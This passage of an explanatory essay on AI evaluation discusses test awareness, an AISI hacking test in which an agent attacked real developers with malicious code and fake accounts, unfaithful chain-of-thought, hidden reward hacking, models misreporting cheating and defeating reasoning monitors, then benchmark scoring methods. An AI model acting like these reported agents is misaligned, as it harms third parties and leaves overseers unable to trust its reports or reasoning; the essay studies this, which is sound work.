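Another weakness of staged scenarios is that the model may notice the staging. An immediate answer gives almost no sign of whether the model took the situation to be real, but a reasoning model sometimes writes down what it thinks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which that model, Google's newest in October 2026, considers tampering with a piece of software and decides against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. An evaluator who saw only the action would record good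 behavior, but the reasoning makes it at best unclear whether the model would have held back if it had expected no paper.

The effect on a score can be estimated. Let a be the share of runs in which the model believes it is in a test. The overall rate of misbehavior is

r = a × r(aware) + (1 − a) × r(unaware)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is run 100 times. In 40 runs it writes that the situation looks like a test, and it misbehaves in one of them. In the other 60 it misbehaves 12 times. The overall rate of misbehavior is 13%, but the rate in runs where the model didn't mention a test is 20%. The second rate is probably the better estimate for ordinary use, where models have less reason to suspect a test.

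How much test awareness changes a model's behavior remains a guess, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, and the runs in which it noticed may have differed in other ways, such as having a clumsier scenario. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of sabotage by the models tested, and discusses test awareness as a limitation of that result. The problem extends to tests of ability, where a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to thezvi, Argon shows much more awareness of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, and the evidence on how much this affects its behavior is mixed.

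Evaluators can also compare a model's written reasoning with what it tells users. AISI gave models a record of earlier work that already included reasoning about sabotage, then examined the cases in which they continued the sabotage. In 65% of these cases, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not match what it presented to the user, compared with 5 to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know what causes the difference. The percentages apply only after sabotage has begun, so they do not measure how often any of these models would start it.

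### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests of hacking ability went wrong, which led to an unusually thorough investigation into why the model had acted as it did. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs such tests under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to learn what a model can do.

The agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's finding that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer refused, and AISI found no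 resulting harm.

AISI was at first unsure how far the agent had believed that everything around it was part of a fictional test, and the agent's written reasoning did not settle the question. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded that it was probably 2026 and that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website that hosted the project. Yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

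If the model believed it was in a simulation, that belief would have made its behavior worse, since attacking an invented person hurts nobody. The usual worry about test awareness is the opposite, that a model will behave better than it otherwise would. Evaluators who treat every sign of awareness as a reason to expect worse behavior in real use would be wrong in this case, because such a belief would be a reason to expect better behavior.

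In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which tested the explanation directly. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, the researchers wrote a standard summary of what the agent had done so far and gave it to Mythos 5, as if the model were in the middle of the task. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

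That edit did not reduce the attacks, as it should have if the model attacked because it took the target for a simulation. When asked, the model often agreed that an attack would do harm, but when the researchers let it continue, it attacked at about the same rate. In its reasoning, it repeatedly concluded, wrongly, that the targets were simulated, and it never gave a faulty argument that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning steps biased toward an outcome that lets the model continue the task.

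This experiment is much better than the ones AISI had criticized a year earlier because it changes one fact at a time and compares the results. The model's stated belief seems to be more a result of its course of action than the cause of it. But the experiment can't rule out that the model disbelieved the edited summary, since a model in the middle of a hacking exercise has some reason to treat an assurance that a target is real as part of the exercise.

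Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% is the rate for a model that had already failed at easier approaches and was close to attacking, not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers in general, or even in hacking tests.

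AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less in its replays and more often said they were being tested. They may attack less because they have better judgment or because they are quicker to spot a reconstructed scenario.

In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed a separate set of four incidents in which Claude reached real systems on the internet during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. Anthropic still names biased reasoning as a recurring problem in these incidents.

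### Reasoning can leave out the cause

AISI's replays cast doubt on one explanation from one model. Other experiments test the general assumption that written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it does.

Nobody can observe the whole process inside a large model, so the tests plant a cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors option C. Suppose the model answers B without the hint and C with it. The hint has probably changed the answer. If the reasoning then works its way to C through arguments about the subject and never mentions the expert, it has left out something that mattered. The measure is

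share mentioned = (switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

A reasoning model's answers vary between runs, so it would have made a few of those switches without any hint. An evaluator has to repeat the question without the hint to estimate how many, and then allow for them.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted these cues in prompts for models told to think step by step, and Anthropic did the same with reasoning models in 2025. In both studies, the models often followed the cue without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues cite such work as a reason to use written reasoning cautiously.

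Models do use the steps they write, but the steps need not contain everything the model uses, as Brauer's experiments with dots showed. This makes the result less surprising. When the model could have answered immediately, as when a hint gives the answer away, the text can be a justification that the model didn't need to reach its answer.

Agents also leave things out of their written reasoning. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating (completing a task by unintended or unauthorized means) had attempted it. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often did not reason about it in their chain of thought.

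Training can make such omissions more common. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The obvious remedy is to penalize these shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

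*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

We can roughly estimate what someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen. If there were 100 shortcuts at first, and the 26% rise in telltale features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, there would then be 126.

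| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The problem appears to have shrunk by about 10% when measured only by the shortcuts that the model mentioned, and by 61% when measured by hacking-related words. But on this assumption, the model was taking a quarter more shortcuts than before, and about four times as many that it didn't mention.

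Mentions of hacking might have dropped in any long training run, so Google looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop, but it comes from one small run and one comparison, and a larger model could respond more or less strongly.

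### What a mention is worth, and what silence is worth

The reasoning is still useful. At the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, even though training had pushed it not to. The damage was also uneven, as a calculation with Google's percentages shows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs and that the reasoning in 1% of honest runs appears to mention one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model took a shortcut is then as follows.

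| What the evaluator finds | 11.2% of shortcuts unmentioned | 36.4% unmentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A mention in the reasoning | 91% | 88% |
| No mention | 1.2% | 3.9% |

A mention in the written reasoning is almost as informative as before, but the absence of one is about three times less reassuring. An evaluator can reasonably treat a written plan to cheat as strong evidence of cheating, but should treat clean reasoning as weak evidence against it, and weaker still if the developer has trained on the reasoning.

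According to thezvi, Google calls monitoring a model's chain of thought one of its most effective techniques for catching misbehavior, and says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google has also asked other companies to keep their models' reasoning transparent. When a developer hides the reasoning from users, as OpenAI does, outside evaluators need special access to check it for signs of test awareness. AISI could analyze the raw reasoning of Mythos 5 because it tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

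There is also reason to expect written reasoning to be most informative on hard tasks, where the stakes are highest. Hard tasks take many steps in sequence, and a model that has to write those steps down cannot easily hide them all. Consistent with this, Gemini 4 Argon could often defeat monitoring of its reasoning in tests when it had a motive to, but doing so lowered its performance on hard tasks. This protection will presumably weaken as models become able to do more without writing anything.

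Researchers therefore have to measure how far each model's reasoning can be trusted, and the tests for this have tended to arrive late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over the content of its chain of thought than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew how much control it had when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this did not exist yet.

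## Where immediate answers are still tested in 2026

Most tests of leading models now let them reason at length before answering. Researchers still score immediate answers when a model can't yet write useful reasoning, and when they want to know how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Tests of factual recall also keep the older tests' format of short questions and answers.

### Base models in training

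A developer has to make many decisions about a base model, such as which web pages to train it on, before it can follow instructions. One way to decide is to train small models on different mixtures of data and compare their scores. Tests of mathematics, programming and free writing are of little use at this stage because small base models fail nearly all of them. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to test base models with multiple-choice questions. The paper presents a standard for running such tests, developed at the Allen Institute for AI.

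OLMES can score a model by the letter it picks or by the probabilities it assigns to each option's wording, the two formats that caused trouble on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Weaker base models need the wording format, while stronger ones can use letters. On ARC-Challenge, the harder half of ARC, Llama 3 8B scores 79.3% by letter and Falcon-7B scores 49.7% by wording. Without such a standard, published scores can be misleading. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which compared wordings, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored almost the same, at 59.4% and 60.2%. In Meta's own figures, which used letters, they were 11 points apart.

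Gu and colleagues also checked which correction for an option's length works best. GPT-3's developers had not explained their choice. Gu and colleagues tried four rules on 15 base models, and on each of two tests a single rule was best for all 15. On HellaSwag, it was dividing the log-probability by the number of characters. On OpenBookQA, it was GPT-3's ratio, which compares an option's probability with and without the question. OLMES therefore sets a separate rule for each test.

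The smallest models can score at chance even on multiple-choice tests. For early decisions about Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how probable the model found the correct answer, whether or not it was the most probable option:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / (bytes in the answer)

A lower number of bits per byte is better. One question is whether Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives "iron" a probability of 1/16 and "magma" 30%. A probability of 1/16 corresponds to 4 bits, and "iron" is four bytes long, so the result is 1 bit per byte. After training on a different mixture of data, the model gives "iron" a probability of 1/4, which corresponds to 2 bits, and the result falls to 0.5. The model gets the question wrong both times, since "magma" is still more probable, but the developer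 can see that the second mixture is better. The Olmo team used this measure for models of up to about 1 billion parameters and ordinary scores for later decisions.

They also turned five short-answer tests into multiple-choice tests. On CoQA, the reading test that GPT-2 took in 2019, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.5 when it wrote its answers and 93.5 when it chose from options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.0 and 89.9. Qwen trailed Llama by 28.5 points on written answers but led by 3.6 on multiple choice, so many of its written answers probably lost points for their form rather than their content.

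### Keeping writing style out of the score

For a similar reason, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) used log-likelihood scoring on tests that often call for a chain of thought in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*. They trained small models to give the next step of a proof immediately. In one example, the model has to help prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother, and the proof has already established that Bob is Alice's father. The premises include that Carol is Bob's mother and that George is Bob's father. Only Carol's line leads to Eve, so the model has to look several steps ahead to choose between them.

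Training began with problems that required looking only a few steps ahead, then gradually moved to harder ones. Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems requiring up to 256 steps of lookahead. With the same amount of computation, it reached only about 45% when trained on the full range of difficulty from the start.

To find out whether the skill carried over to other problems, the team tested a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 14 reasoning benchmarks. On 13 of them, they compared the probabilities the model gave to answer labels such as "True", "False" and "Unknown". The training had not taught the model to explain its reasoning, so grading written solutions would have measured its writing style as well as its reasoning. The gradually trained version beat the other version on 11 of the 14 benchmarks, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. On one version of ProofWriter, a test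 of deduction from stated rules, it scored 54.9%, compared with 40.6% for the other.

The comparison is fair because both models had learned to answer immediately, but the team trained each model only once. It does not show that gradual training improves the reasoning a model writes out. Huang and colleagues expect stronger unwritten reasoning to shorten a chain of thought by preventing wrong steps, but they leave most of that question to future work.

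### Recalling facts

Extra reasoning should matter least on tests of recall, and o3's SimpleQA score stayed at about 49% at every effort level. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, has the highest SimpleQA score in *simple-evals*, at 62.5%, although o3 beats it by about 14 points on GPQA.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found much the same with 14 reasoning models on three knowledge tests. When o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning, its accuracy barely changed. They argue that when a question gives no clues to its answer, as with a stranger's birthday, more processing by the same model cannot add information it lacks.

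But low effort still allows some reasoning, so these results do not show that an immediate answer would be just as good. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Each model had up to 100 attempts at each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 1,000 simple template questions. For every model on both tests, thinking raised the chance that at least one attempt was right, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Yet 90% of the SimpleQA questions required only a single fact, and thinking did not clearly help more on the more complex ones.

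The team then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model answered 26.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly this way, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. The extra computation alone helped, whereas the dots that LaMDA printed in 2022 had not. Past about 2,000 tokens, more repetition lowered the model's performance.

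Real reasoning helped more than the repeated sentence, apparently because it brought up related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit. But the model generates these facts itself, and when some were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong too.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of them by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 points for popular facts.

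These findings are compatible if a little reasoning is enough to retrieve most of what a model can reach. Zhao and colleagues note that switching thinking on can help, but that the benefit of further thinking levels off. Models may still be able to reason better about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by just over a point on two tests of factual questions, but did not help on MATH. An evaluator who wants to know what a model has learned should therefore allow some reasoning, even when the questions need no calculation.

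### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Longer reasoning can also make a model guess more often. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise say they didn't know. On SimpleQA, more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one case, when asked what year a researcher had received an honor, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" in its reasoning without finding any new evidence, and its answer was wrong.

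Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this tendency with 3,000 questions, each asked once. It lets models reason before they give a short answer, and defines

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

One measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to the questions it doesn't get right. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%, both at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI figures are not strictly comparable with Google's because the October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

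A model could get a hallucination rate of zero by never answering, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three on net score, so despite its low hallucination rate it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Fable 5.1 appears to have the most knowledge, but Carbon may be the better choice for someone who can't check the answers.

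### Setting up a problem and doing the arithmetic

Researchers also forbid written reasoning to find out which part of a task needs it. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides word problems into two skills, finding the right expression and calculating its value, and tests them together and separately. The last column gives the average gain in percentage points from letting the four largest models reason in writing.

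| Test | Question | Correct answer | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | +62.8 |
| Arithmetic only | 12 × (50/60) = ? | 10 | +58.7 |
| Setup with numbers | The same word problem | 12 × (50/60) | +17.6 |
| Setup with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) | +6.7 |

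The seven models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They answered without worked examples, using greedy decoding. The problems came from GSM8K and from SVAMP, a set of one-step problems, some with irrelevant numbers.

GPT-4o-mini rewrote the GSM8K problems with letters in place of numbers. Software checked each rewrite by putting the numbers back into its answer expression and comparing the result with the known answer, and the researchers corrected the failures by hand. GPT-4o-mini also graded the algebraic expressions that the models gave as answers, and it agreed with people on 94% of 120 samples.

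Without written reasoning, the models were better at finding the expression than at calculating its value, even when they were given the expression. A low direct score on GSM8K may therefore mean that a model understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong. Sprague and colleagues had likewise found that written steps help mainly with carrying out a plan. Calculation errors might also explain some of GPT-3's poor mathematics scores on MMLU, but older models may have had more trouble setting up the problems. In 2022, writing an equation before the answer did not improve LaMDA's score on GSM8K.

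The models still often made mistakes in setup. With letters in place of numbers and no written reasoning, Llama 3 8B found the right expression for 45.7% of problems and Qwen2.5-32B for 76.8%. The comparison also somewhat favors setup over calculation, because a model can build a long expression over many forward passes, much as it does in a chain of thought, but has only a few tokens in which to produce a number.

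In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues avoided this difficulty by looking inside a single forward pass. They gave Llama 3 8B one problem that called for 5 + 3 and another that called for 11 − 7, then copied the activations of one layer from the first run into the second. Copying layer 14 made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so that layer carried the operation but not yet the numbers. Copying layer 18 made it answer 8, the result of the first problem. The model had therefore chosen the operation before it did the calculation, without writing anything. They used only problems of one or two steps because models often fail longer ones in a single pass.

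### Measuring unwritten reasoning

Safety researchers now test direct answers to measure what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. The more it can work out this way, the less a monitor can learn from the reasoning it does write. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve math problems that take people about 3.5 minutes without written reasoning. He cautioned that the human times were a model's estimates.

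### Reasoning models forced to answer immediately

A test that forbids written reasoning is unfamiliar to a reasoning model, so a low score may reflect that unfamiliarity as well as a lack of ability.

Grading can cause some of the damage. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) graded small models on ARC-Challenge by the first character of their replies. Across four wordings of the prompt, accuracy varied by 56.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning, compared with 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The model trained on R1's reasoning was the only reasoning model compared, and Karmakar and Chatterjee do not claim to know why its accuracy varied so much.

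They did test this grading rule on written reasoning. When they asked five ordinary instruction-tuned models to reason before answering, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, because the replies began with words such as "Let" or "First" instead of an answer. Searching the same replies for a final answer raised accuracy to 75.5%.

Unfamiliarity with answering immediately could also exaggerate the benefit of thinking, because a model trained mostly with thinking on may do better in that mode even when the reasoning contributes nothing. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by leaving thinking on but replacing the reasoning with "Let me think," written either once or many times. The model did consistently better with the repeated version, so the extra computation had an effect of its own. This does not rule out a further penalty for switching thinking off.

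The objection is weaker for models also trained to answer without thinking, such as Qwen3, as long as the evaluator uses the model's own non-thinking setting instead of inserting an empty chain of thought.

For other reasoning models, an immediate score is best read as a lower bound, because a high score is good evidence that the model can do the task without writing, but a low score is weak evidence that it can't. Further training might change the result, as it did for Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy on the longest proofs depended heavily on the order of its training problems. This matters most for safety tests, where a low score would be reassuring. Outside evaluators can't run the test at all on a model such as Claude Fable 5, which reasons on every request, because they can't switch the reasoning off.
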